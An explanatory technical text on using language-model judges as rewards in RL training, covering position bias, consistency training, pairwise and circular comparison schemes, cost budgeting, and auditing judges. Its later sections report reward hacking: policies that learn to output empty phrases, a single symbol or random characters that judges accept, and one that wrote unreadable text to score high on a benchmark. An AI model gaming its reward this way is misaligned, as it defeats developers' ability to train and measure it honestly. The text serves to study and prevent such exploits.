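Counting wins makes sense only if the pairwise verdicts are consistent with a single ranking. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six small and medium-sized judges on school texts and student essays, and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the two texts were swapped. They found practically no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

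### Measuring position bias

A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on the order of the responses. To measure this, a developer runs each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge's preferred response changes. Brocai and Becker also report primacy, the share of flipped pairs in which the judge chose whichever response came first both times.

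Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and flips on 20. In 15 of the 20 it picks whichever response comes first, and in the other five it picks whichever comes second. The flip rate is 20% and primacy is 75%. Over all 200 judgments, the judge picks the first response 110 times, or 55%. Without ties, the excess over 50% always equals

flip rate × (primacy − 0.5)

which here is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. A judge whose flips go equally in both directions would therefore pick the first response exactly half the time, however often it flipped. A developer who looked only at that share would miss the problem.

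Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that Qwen3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when they reran a pair unchanged, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1, but changed its verdict on 19% of pairs when they reversed the order.

### Flip rates of current judges

Norman and colleagues measured flip rates for 17 judges in March and April 2026. They used JudgeBench and MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers with human verdicts. These are some of the results:

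| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

The two best judges flipped less on JudgeBench, whose questions are harder but have definite answers. They chose the correct response in about 96% of its pairs, and a judge that can work out the answer should be less affected by the order.

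Flip rates can be much higher where there is no right answer. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot responses containing advertising. Reversing the order of the responses produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average, and 24% of the time for the best judge.

Flips are also more common when two responses are close in quality. In Brocai and Becker's tests on how easy school texts are to read, GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 34% of pairs in the closest quarter and 4% in the furthest quarter. Rollouts for the same prompt come from the same policy and are often close in quality, so a judge will probably flip more often in training than on a benchmark where one response is clearly better.

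The direction of the bias varies too. Among pairs where swapping the order changed its choice, GPT-5.4-mini chose the first text 97% of the time when judging readability, but only 3% of the time when judging student essays. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when comparing summaries, chose the second one in both orders 794 times and the first one in both orders only once. A fixed correction that helps on one task could make the bias worse on another.

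There is little evidence on whether reasoning reduces position bias. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited built-in reasoning in most models that have it, so their figures can't show its effect. On JudgeBench, Whitehouse and colleagues found that a 70B Llama model that reasons at length, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, was right in both orders on 46.0% of pairs, compared with 48.6% for the ordinary 70B Llama model. In earlier work, though, judges generally became less consistent when told to skip the explanation.

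Reasoning doesn't remove position bias. In the tests described in *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between a machine-learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Even strong models often chose correctly in only one of the two orders, and several reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the original design came second. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation in that order identified the flaw 92% of the time, so these correct choices were mostly not lucky guesses.

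### Effects on training

If the trainer picks the order at random for each comparison, position bias mainly adds noise. With eight rollouts and a flip rate of 20%, the order decides the winner in about six of the 28 comparisons. Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm when the aim is to rank many texts. Across their judges and datasets, the correlation between consistency and ranking accuracy was 0.90 for the furthest pairs and 0.25 for the closest. This is less reassuring for GRPO, which turns chance differences in win counts into full-sized updates even when all eight rollouts are equally good.

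Showing rollouts to the judge in a fixed order favours some over others. Suppose all eight rollouts are equally good, the judge picks the first response 60% of the time, and the trainer always puts the lower-numbered rollout first. Rollout 1 comes first in all seven of its comparisons and wins an average of 4.2, while rollout 8 always comes second and wins an average of 2.8.

If the numbering is arbitrary, this advantage goes to different kinds of response in different groups, so over many prompts it still acts as noise. It becomes a systematic bias if the numbering is related to the text. For instance, a system that numbers rollouts in the order they finish will tend to put short ones first, so a judge that favours the first response would train the policy to write less.

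If every rollout is compared with a single reference response that always comes first, a judge that favours the first position puts all the rollouts at the same disadvantage. If the bias is strong, nearly all of them lose, which leaves the policy little to learn from. The training studies described here did not compare fixed and random orders, so it is unknown how much a fixed order harms the finished policy.

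### Judging both orders

The most direct way to correct position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and discard pairs with contradictory verdicts, as Raychev and colleagues did with online DPO. A judge whose verdicts depended only on position would then have no influence on the policy. However, their trainer added up the two verdicts and counted an unreadable one as zero, so a pair with only one readable verdict stayed in training, even though the other order hadn't confirmed that verdict.

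With GRPO, a developer can instead count a contradictory pair as half a win for each response, which keeps every rollout in the group. This can work even with a very biased judge. In Brocai and Becker's readability test, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. After they combined the two orders, Gemma's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano.

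Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls and corrects only errors that depend on position. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response will pick it in both orders.

### Training the judge to be consistent

Developers can also try to train the bias out of the judge. Raychev and colleagues rewarded their reasoning judges for consistency. For each pair of responses, the judge generated eight judgments in each order. A correct judgment received a reward of 1, plus another 1 if the majority was correct in both orders.

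The bonus had no effect because it doubled the reward of every correct judgment in a group. Let a be a judgment's ordinary reward (1 if correct, 0 if not), and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of these rewards in the group. If the bonus multiplies every reward by c, the mean and the standard deviation also grow by a factor of c, so the advantage is

(c·a − c·m) / (c·s) = (a − m) / s

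and c disappears. With six correct judgments out of eight, each correct one has an advantage of 0.58 whether it earns 1 or 2. (GRPO adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is not quite exact.)

Dropping the division would not make this bonus useful. Correct judgments would then have an advantage of 0.5 with the bonus and 0.25 without it, but the larger updates would go to pairs that the judge already gets right in both orders, rather than to pairs where its verdict depends on the order.

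Whitehouse and colleagues tried a stricter rule for J1, which gave a reward of 1 only if the judge was right in both orders. To apply it, they put both orders of each pair in the same training batch. Whether normalisation cancels the effect of such a rule depends on how the trainer matches the judgments. If it matches each judgment with a single judgment in the other order, two correct judgments in the same group can receive different rewards, so the effect does not cancel.

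With that kind of matching, the expected reward is the judge's accuracy in one order multiplied by its accuracy in the other. If the judge is right 90% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, the expected reward is 0.27. One more percentage point of accuracy in the weak order raises it by 0.009, while one more in the strong order raises it by 0.003. Training therefore puts more weight on the weak order. If the trainer used majority votes instead, a pair would earn no reward unless both majorities were right, so the judge would learn nothing from pairs on which position changes its majority verdict.

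In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a different kind of consistency by training a judge on its own verdicts instead of human labels. For each pair of responses, they set the correct label by combining the average of the judge's current verdicts with the average of its labels from earlier rounds. If five of eight current verdicts favoured A but most earlier labels favoured B, the label could still be B. A judgment earned 1 for matching the label and −1 for contradicting it. Matching judgments earned another 0.1 if their written critiques were among the most similar to the others in the group.

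Nothing in this reward compares the two orders, and a judge that always chose the first response would agree with itself perfectly. Even so, the trained judge depended less on order. The results below are for Qwen3-4B:

| Judge | RewardBench, one order | RewardBench, right in both orders | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.6 | 69.7 | 50.0 |
| Trained on labelled verdicts | 80.0 | 71.4 | 51.1 |
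| ConsistRM | 80.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 |

If the scores for one order are typical of both, the share of cases in which the judge was right in only one order is twice the gap between the first two columns. That share was about 18% for the untrained judge, 17% after training on labelled verdicts, and 12% with ConsistRM. Most of ConsistRM's gain on RewardBench therefore came from reduced position bias.

The method did use some human labels to remove pairs that the untrained model judged correctly in all eight attempts. The researchers tested the judge on benchmarks but did not train a policy with it.

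### Writing-Zero

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained a 32B judge for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. They addressed position bias during this training, then used the judge to train policies. The judge reads two responses, writes criteria and a critique, and scores each response from 0 to 10.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the example judgments, and it scored the first response higher about 60% of the time. The researchers kept only the 500 of 1,000 pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders. After training on these examples, the new judge favoured the second response. Reinforcement learning on pairs in both orders then brought the overall rate at which it preferred the first response close to 50%, but the rate still varied from batch to batch.

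To reduce this variation, they weighted correct verdicts according to how often the judge had chosen each position in the batch. Suppose a batch has 128 verdicts, 80 for the first response and 48 for the second. The advantage of each correct verdict for a first response is multiplied by 48/64 = 0.75, and that of each correct verdict for a second response by 80/64 = 1.25. Because the weight is applied after the advantage is normalised, it doesn't cancel out, as the bonus did in Raychev and colleagues' experiment. The preference varied visibly less with the weighting.

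For policy training, they picked one rollout from each group at random as the reference. They gave an advantage of 1 to every rollout that beat it and −1 to every other rollout, with no further normalisation. They had considered using a good response from an earlier round as the reference, but it would have become too easy to beat as the policy improved.

If a random reference is unusually strong or weak, nearly all the rollouts lose or nearly all win. The researchers therefore dropped prompts with very one-sided results. In a group of 16, they kept a prompt only if between 4 and 12 rollouts won.

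They compared these policies with ones trained by ordinary GRPO against a scalar reward model. The policies started either from Qwen3-32B-Base or from the company's own fine-tuned model:

| Policy | WritingBench | In-house writing test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Trained with scalar model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Trained with pairwise judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
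| Trained with scalar model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Trained with pairwise judge | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The score of 8.87 is misleading. The policy trained from the base model with the scalar model scored highest on WritingBench, a public benchmark, even though it had begun writing largely unreadable text. It scored much lower on the in-house test, which used a separate reward model whose scores agreed well with human ratings. Its responses were also about 45% longer than those of the judge-trained policy, and its passages explaining how well it had met the request were seven times as long.

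On the company's own preference data, the pairwise judge picked the better response in 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the scalar reward model, which had far more training data. The less accurate reward model again trained the better policy, at least on the in-house test.

The experiment doesn't show that pairwise judging caused the improvement, because the training algorithm changed along with the reward model. The human evaluation was also less decisive. In 166 comparisons between the two policies that started from the fine-tuned model, people preferred the judge-trained policy 28 times and the other 18 times, and rated the two equal in the remaining 120. A split of 28 to 18 could easily arise by chance.

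### Circular comparisons and all pairs at NVIDIA

NVIDIA has trained openly released models both by comparing responses in a circle and by comparing all pairs. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge built on a 235B Qwen3 model and trained on pairs in both orders. At each step, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 128 prompts. The developers compared each response with the next one and the last with the first, which took 2,048 judgments per step instead of the 15,360 needed to compare every pair.

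When responses are paired in a circle, each one comes first once and second once. If the judge adds half a point to whichever response comes first, every response gains a quarter of a point on average, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean. The circle therefore cancels a constant position bonus without extra judge calls, but it doesn't cancel a bias that is stronger for some pairs than for others.

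The judge gave each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranked the pair from 1 (first response far better) to 6 (second far better). If the helpfulness scores were equal, the developers added 3.5 minus the ranking to the first response's score and subtracted the same amount from the second's. For example, two responses with scores of 4 and a ranking of 3 would get 4.5 and 3.5, so even the slightest preference separated tied responses by a full point. Each response's base reward was the average of its scores from its two comparisons.

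The policy's responses grew quickly in training, mostly because it reasoned for longer. The judge received only the final answers and couldn't penalise the extra reasoning, so the developers added a length adjustment to the reward. Within each group of responses, the one with the shortest reasoning gets a weight of 1, the one with the longest gets 0, and the rest are scaled linearly between them by length. The adjustment is half the difference between a response's weight and the group's average weight. For three responses with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the adjustments are +0.25, 0 and −0.25.

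The final answers had a similar adjustment. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer could each earn another 0.5, but only if their base rewards were in about the top fifth of the group. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without loss of accuracy. One weakness of the formula is that it ignores the size of the differences, so responses with 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 tokens of reasoning would get the same adjustments as those in the example.

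*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the same score combination and length control but went back to comparing every pair, to get a higher-quality training signal. This takes 7.5 times as many comparisons as the circle, but the stage lasted only about 30 steps, so the total was around 460,000 comparisons. Comparing all pairs doesn't automatically balance the positions, so a developer who switches from a circle also has to randomise the order within each pair or run both orders.

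The finished model averaged 83.5 on Arena-Hard v2, compared with 67.7 for Nemotron 3 Nano, which started from the same pretrained model. But the two models also differed in their fine-tuning data and most of their other training stages, and the developers didn't separately test the change from comparing responses in a circle to comparing all pairs.

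## Budgeting for the cost and delay of a judge

The cost of a judge depends on the number of judgments, how much text the judge reads and writes for each one, and how long GPUs (the processors that run these models) sit idle before the policy receives its rewards.

### A simple cost model

Two formulas give a first estimate:

- tokens written per step = judge calls per step × tokens written per call
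- step time = generation + judging + update

Take a step with 1,024 rollouts, each graded once. The 8B reasoning judge that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained averaged 982 tokens of reasoning per judgment, so it would write about a million tokens per step. A direct judge writes only the grade, about one token per call, or roughly a thousand per step. (The researchers give their batch size as 1,024 without specifying whether that counts prompts or rollouts. If it counts prompts, eight rollouts for each would bring the reasoning judge to about eight million tokens per step.)

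The gap in cost is smaller than the thousandfold difference in tokens written, because both judges also have to read the prompt, the response and the grading instructions. If that input is 1,000 tokens per call, the direct judge processes 1,001 tokens and the reasoning judge 1,982, about twice as many. Writing is slower than reading, though, because a GPU can read many tokens at once but writes them one after another. If writing one token takes as much GPU time as reading five, the reasoning judge costs 5.9 times as much as a direct judge of the same size. With 4,000 tokens to read, it costs 2.2 times as much, so reasoning adds proportionally less to the cost of judging long responses.

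### What judging has cost in practice

Liu and colleagues ran the policy on four servers with eight A100 GPUs each and the reasoning judge on four more. Training for 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or six minutes per step, and used 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge. With a pairwise judge, training on the same hardware took roughly six times as long, so 1,200 steps would take about a month. The policy's work per step was the same, so judging must have taken at least five sixths of that time.

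Building the judge took less compute than using it. One pass of fine-tuning took about ten hours on eight GPUs, and the reasoning judges needed two or three passes. Reinforcement learning took another 20 to 40 hours on 32 GPUs. The total is between 800 and 1,520 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to produce the gold judge's labels. A developer can use the finished judge to train more than one policy.

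Judging can take more than half of the time in a training step, even without long reasoning. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B policy to answer medical questions. The judge, Qwen3-32B, checked each response against a list of criteria, one call per criterion. Its built-in reasoning was off, but it wrote a short explanation before each verdict. With 512 rollouts and an average of 11.5 criteria per response, each step needed 5,888 calls. Judging took about 60 seconds per step, generation 40 and the update 15, although the judge had as many GPUs as the policy.

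At the other extreme, *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2025) measured a run in which a 7B judge scored the responses of a 14B policy. Judging took only 7% of the time and generation took 71%, so a faster judge would have saved little. A developer should therefore time the three stages over a few steps before deciding what to optimise.

### Judging while the policy is still writing

In the simplest arrangement, the judge starts after the last rollout is finished. A trainer can instead send each rollout to the judge as soon as it is complete. This is called asynchronous judging, and in the ideal case

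step time = the longer of generation and judging + update

Zhou and colleagues calculated what this would save with their own judge and with a faster one that needed 18 seconds:

| Judging time | Stages in sequence | Ideal overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 115 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 18 seconds | 73 seconds | 55 seconds |

With the faster judge, judging no longer adds time to the step. But the formula slightly underestimates the step time because the judge can't start until the first rollouts arrive. If they take 10 seconds, 60 seconds of judging can't end before second 70, and the step takes at least 85 seconds.

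Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, measured the effect. Their reward combines a judge's scores on criteria written for each prompt, an overall score from the same judge, and programs that check countable requirements such as length. They timed steps with two judges and with rewards that needed no judge:

| Reward | Generation and judging | Rest of step | Total | Increase |
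|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 154 s | 159 s | 313 s | |
| Slower judge, in sequence | 156 + 247 s | 160 s | 563 s | 79.9% |
| Slower judge, overlapped | 291 s | 158 s | 449 s | 43.5% |
| Faster judge, overlapped | 179 s | 158 s | 337 s | 7.7% |

For the slower judge, the formula predicts a step time of 247 + 160 = 407 seconds. The actual step took 449 seconds, so overlap saved about three quarters as much time as predicted.

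The last column covers only time. The policy ran on 16 GPUs and the judge on another 16, so even the run that took 7.7% longer occupied more than twice as much GPU time per step as the run without a judge. The actual figure may be lower, because the judge's GPUs belonged to a shared service and other jobs could have used them when this run didn't need them. The combined reward also scored lower on RewardBench 2 with the faster judge (78.1) than with the slower one (85.1), and the researchers didn't compare policies trained with the two.

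### When the judge takes GPUs from the policy

Overlap saves time most reliably when the judge has its own GPUs. If the developer has a fixed number of GPUs, each one assigned to the judge slows down the policy.

Suppose a training step on eight GPUs spends 30 seconds on generation, 30 on judging and 40 on the update, or 100 in all. If four of the GPUs run only the judge, each stage has half as many GPUs and takes twice as long. Even if generation and judging overlap perfectly, they take 60 seconds and the update takes another 80. The step then lasts 140 seconds, and the judge's GPUs are idle for 80 of them.

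Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *StageBreaker*, found a similar result when training models that generate video. Moving the judge to dedicated GPUs and overlapping its work with generation slowed training by 20–29%. The judge was a vision-language model that reasoned at length about each video. Its GPUs were idle for 64% of each step, while the policy's GPUs spent 13% of each step waiting for the last scores.

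Text generation leaves more idle time for judging because responses vary so much in length. In the runs of Gao, Zhao and colleagues, three quarters of the responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000. Most GPUs finish early and wait, and judging can use that time. A video model takes nearly the same time for every video, so it leaves less idle time, which probably explains part of the contrast between text and video. Overlapping reward computation with generation made text training 1.48, 1.35 and 1.18 times as fast for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These runs mixed judged questions with mathematics and coding, so the gain includes time saved on running code tests. The gain was smallest for the largest policy, which also had the highest limit on response length and spent more of each step generating.

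A judge can also share the policy's GPUs. Gao, Zhao and colleagues tried this because a GPU reserved for their judge used only about 23% of its capacity. To save GPU memory, their system keeps most of the judge's layers in the server's ordinary memory and loads them as needed. Software that lets two programs run on one GPU simultaneously made training steps up to 1.25 times as fast as sharing without it. The figure doesn't measure how much time sharing saves over dedicated GPUs.

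Peng and colleagues reduced the delay in video training by starting the update before the judge's scores arrived. In GRPO, the reward affects a rollout's gradient mainly by multiplying it, so the policy's GPUs can compute the rest while the judge is still scoring. With clipping, the gradient has two possible forms, depending on the sign of the advantage, and the system keeps both until the sign is known. This takes little memory because video training usually adjusts only a small set of added weights. The system also gives part of the policy's work to the judge's idle GPUs. These and other changes made training up to 1.41 times as fast as running the stages in sequence.

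### Smaller judges and shorter reasoning

The simplest way to reduce the cost is to use a smaller judge. Zhou and colleagues measured how this affects policies by training the same 7B policy with five judges. They also measured each judge's agreement with human experts on 940 criteria using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-4.1 graded the trained policies on 500 conversations from HealthBench and on a second medical test, LLMEval-Med.

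| Judge | Agreement with experts | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 23.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.58 | 45.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3, 30B-A3B | 0.74 | 48.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 0.76 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.74 | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3, 235B-A22B | 0.80 | 56.6 | 65.8 |

The second judge in the table, which needed only 18 seconds, has about as many parameters as Qwen3-32B but uses only around three billion of them for each token. Using it lost 7.5 points, more than a fifth of the 33 points that training with Qwen3-32B gained, though Zhou and colleagues call the loss slight. Its agreement with experts did not predict this loss, since gpt-oss-120b had the same kappa and produced a policy that scored almost eight points higher. Above 32 billion parameters, a larger judge brought almost no further improvement, so a developer with these results would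 choose the 32B judge.

Shortening the reasoning saves more tokens. Per step of 1,024 rollouts, Liu and colleagues' judge with full-length reasoning would generate about one million tokens, the one with medium-length reasoning about 205,000 (80% fewer), and the one with short reasoning about 44,000 (96% fewer). But policies trained with either of the shorter-reasoning judges had lower gold scores on average.

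### Reasoning only about uncertain cases

A judge could also save its reasoning for the cases that need it. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) describes such a method. The model first gives several quick answers to the same question. If at least 80% of them agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise it writes out several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best. About 58% of the benchmark examples needed no long reasoning.

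If the same share of rollouts were uncertain in training and the judge wrote one 982-token chain for each of them, it would average about 412 tokens per rollout, plus a few for the quick answers. With three chains per uncertain rollout, the average would be 1,237, more than the 982 it would use to write one chain for every rollout. The method therefore saves tokens mainly compared with judges that already take a vote over several chains.

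Xue and colleagues report good accuracy on RM-Bench (76.4 for the 14B version), but the method might do less well in training. Agreement among quick answers shows that the judge is confident, but it can be confidently wrong, as Liu and colleagues' direct judges were. If a policy learned to write text that misleads the judge when it answers quickly, the quick answers would probably agree and the judge would never reason about the text. A developer could limit this risk by also sending a random sample of the confident cases for full reasoning, to measure how often the quick answers are wrong.

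Weng and colleagues use a simpler rule. Their judge reasons about the overall score and the important criteria, but not about criteria with a weight of 1 or 2. In preliminary trials they noticed no loss in reward quality, but they give no figures and didn't train a policy without the shortcut.

### Caching and combining calls

Caching can reduce a judge's cost and delay without changing what the judge writes. A server can store its internal representation of a text and reuse it when another call begins with the same text. In Zhou and colleagues' prompt, the conversation comes before the criterion, so the 11 or 12 calls about one response all begin the same way. The server could therefore process the conversation once instead of once per criterion. It would still have to process the detailed instructions every time, because they come after the criterion. Caching leaves the judge's input unchanged,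 so it should not affect policy quality. Moving the instructions to the front would save more, but it could change some verdicts, so a developer would have to test it.

A judge can also check all the criteria in one call, as in *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). This would reduce the calls per step in Zhou and colleagues' setup from 5,888 to 512. Both teams report improved policies, but their methods differ in too many other ways to show whether combining the calls makes the rewards worse. Wu and colleagues also revise the criteria during training. The revisions run in the background while the judge uses criteria at most one version old, so training seldom has to wait.

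Fixed criteria reduce computation further, because a model can write them once before training and the judge can use them for every rollout. Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write criteria for 1,865 benchmark prompts, which took about ten minutes. An open-weight model with 397 billion parameters needed six hours on 16 GPUs for the same job, and using its criteria lowered the reward's RewardBench 2 score only from 85.1 to 84.5. The researchers trained policies with GPT-5's criteria but not with the open-weight model's, so it is unknown how the switch would affect a policy.

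### What the same compute could buy elsewhere

Money spent on reasoning could pay for a larger direct judge instead. Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, though they didn't set out to match compute. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If every judge reads 1,000 tokens per call and the reasoning judges write about 1,000 more, the 14B direct judge needs about 28 trillion operations per call, the 8B reasoning judge 32 trillion and the 4B reasoning judge 16 trillion. By this measure, the direct judge used about as much compute as the 8B reasoning judge and nearly twice as much as the 4B one, yet only the policies trained with the direct judge ended up with poor gold scores. So more compute alone doesn't explain why the policies trained with reasoning judges got better gold scores.

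The answer changes if the budget is GPU time. If writing a token takes as long as reading five, as assumed earlier, the 4B reasoning judge uses as much GPU time as a direct judge of about 24 billion parameters, and the 8B reasoning judge uses as much as a direct judge of about 47 billion. Liu and colleagues tested no direct judge that large, so it is unknown whether one would do more than delay reward hacking.

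On stories, direct judges in Raychev and colleagues' experiment usually produced the policies with higher gold ratings at the same size, while generating far less text. Matching compute would therefore strengthen the case for direct judges on that task.

Weng and colleagues compared a cheap scalar model with their more expensive judge. They trained the same 7B policy with each reward, keeping the prompts, the number of rollouts and the training budget fixed, and averaged the results over two tests of instruction following and one of writing:

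| Reward | Average | Writing test alone |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 40.3 | 50.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 44.2 | 58.7 |
| Judge with criteria | 47.2 | 57.9 |
| Judge with criteria and overall score | 47.8 | 58.4 |
| The same, plus programs | 49.9 | 59.3 |

The training budget here covers only the policy. The judge had 35 billion parameters and needed a separate call for every criterion, while the scalar model processed each response once. For writing, the extra computation brought almost no improvement. For instruction following, the judge was clearly better, but adding programs that need no GPU then raised the average by another 2.1 points, more than three times the gain from the overall score. Programs should therefore come first in the budget wherever they can check part of the task.

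Another option is to spend the judge's compute on more rollouts. In Zhou and colleagues' setup, judging took eight GPUs 60 seconds, and generating 512 rollouts took eight GPUs 40 seconds. The judging time could have produced 768 more rollouts, for a total of 1,280 per step, if a reward model that needed negligible compute had scored them all, though the update would also have taken longer. A larger group gives GRPO a better estimate of the average reward, but it also gives the policy more chances to find responses that the reward model overrates. The training studies discussed so far don't test which effect is stronger.

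They also don't compare a reasoning judge with human labels of equal cost. The judge's half of Liu and colleagues' run took 3,840 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour and $5 per careful human comparison, the same money would buy about 1,500 comparisons. That is few for training a reward model from scratch, since even the small preference set in *Think-RM* had 6,000 pairs. Adding them to a large existing set would probably help little, because gold reward grew slowly with extra comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' analysis. The labels might help much more if people compared responses from the policy in training, which existing preference data doesn't cover.

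## Auditing a judge for exploitable errors before training

When a question has a known answer, a developer can give that answer to the judge, which then only has to check whether the response matches it. These reference-based judges are accurate on ordinary responses, but many also accept a single punctuation mark as correct, and some policies trained against them have learned to output little besides that. A developer can search for such errors before starting a training run.

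### What average accuracy hides

Suppose a judge decides correctly on 980 of 1,000 ordinary responses but also accepts every response that is just a single bracket. Its measured accuracy is still 98%, because the test set contains no such response. In training, a policy that writes a single bracket by chance earns a reward and may eventually stop solving problems.

Random errors do much less harm than exploitable ones, because a policy can't learn to cause them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained policies to write code and randomly changed some of the test results. When the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 5% to 50%, the peak score fell only from 0.892 to 0.878.

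*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their structure matters more than their rate. It describes an experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) that used arithmetic problems and a checker with built-in errors. When the checker accepted any response containing a certain word, the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a built-in error worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

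### Empty answers that judges accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy was a 7B Qwen2.5 model, and the judge was the 72B version. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses were the same short phrase introducing a line of reasoning, with nothing after it, and the rest were similar. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

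The researchers then submitted ten empty answers to a range of judges, using more than 18,000 questions in mathematics and other subjects. Four were a blank or a punctuation mark, and six were opening phrases with no solution after them. All ten are wrong for every question, so each acceptance is a false positive. The last column shows each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa.

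| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, fine-tuned on ordinary responses | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, with empty answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

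The 72B Qwen model agreed with people more often than the 7B one, but it accepted empty answers five times as often. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. In support of this idea, removing the question from the prompt lowered the 72B model's false-positive rate from 79% to 3% on MATH and from 88% to zero on GSM8K. On a set of general questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and judges often need to see such questions to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

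Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably protect the judge. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five judgments, the 72B model's average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the 7B model's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The last row of the table shows the results of the researchers' repair. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then fine-tuned a judge on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. None of the ten test answers appeared among the new examples. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, which had already cut the average rate to 1.1% in an earlier judge. The fragments helped most with the worst-case rate. They had little effect on accuracy on ordinary responses, which fell by half a point on one benchmark and rose by two points on a harder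 one. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy with the repaired judge.

### A more accurate judge that failed in training

For mathematics, developers often check answers with a rule-based program such as Math-Verify. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such programs and found that the answers they accepted were correct more than 99% of the time. But the programs rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, such as an angle given as 45° when the reference answer was π/4.

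To recover these answers, the researchers had a small language model recheck whatever the program rejected. They tried a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and a version they fine-tuned on about 20,000 of the model's own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o. They tested both models on real answers that the program had rejected and on 13 types of fake answer.

| | Base judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
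| Accepted answers that were correct | 68% | 73% |
| Correct answers that it accepted | 49% | 62% |
| Fake answers accepted, all 13 types | 12.3% | 18.8% |
| Fake answers accepted, random text | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Policy's best average on math tests | 57.3 | 55.6 |

With the program alone, the policy's average was 55.0. Adding the base judge raised it by 2.3 points, while adding the more accurate fine-tuned judge raised it by almost nothing. About 450 steps into training, the policy's reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply while its reward from GPT-4o, the gold judge here, fell. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or a long string of random characters.

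The policy never exploited the base judge, although that judge also accepted many fake answers and was twice as likely to accept random text. Testing the judges on fake answers would not have clearly shown which one was safe. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to find the base judge's flaws.

They also tested xVerify, a fine-tuned direct judge. Its 3B version accepted only 0.4% of the fake answers, and in training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the gold judge's through step 550. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that policies exploited direct judges, but those judges had to grade overall quality without a reference. xVerify compares two short answers, which is much easier to do in one step.

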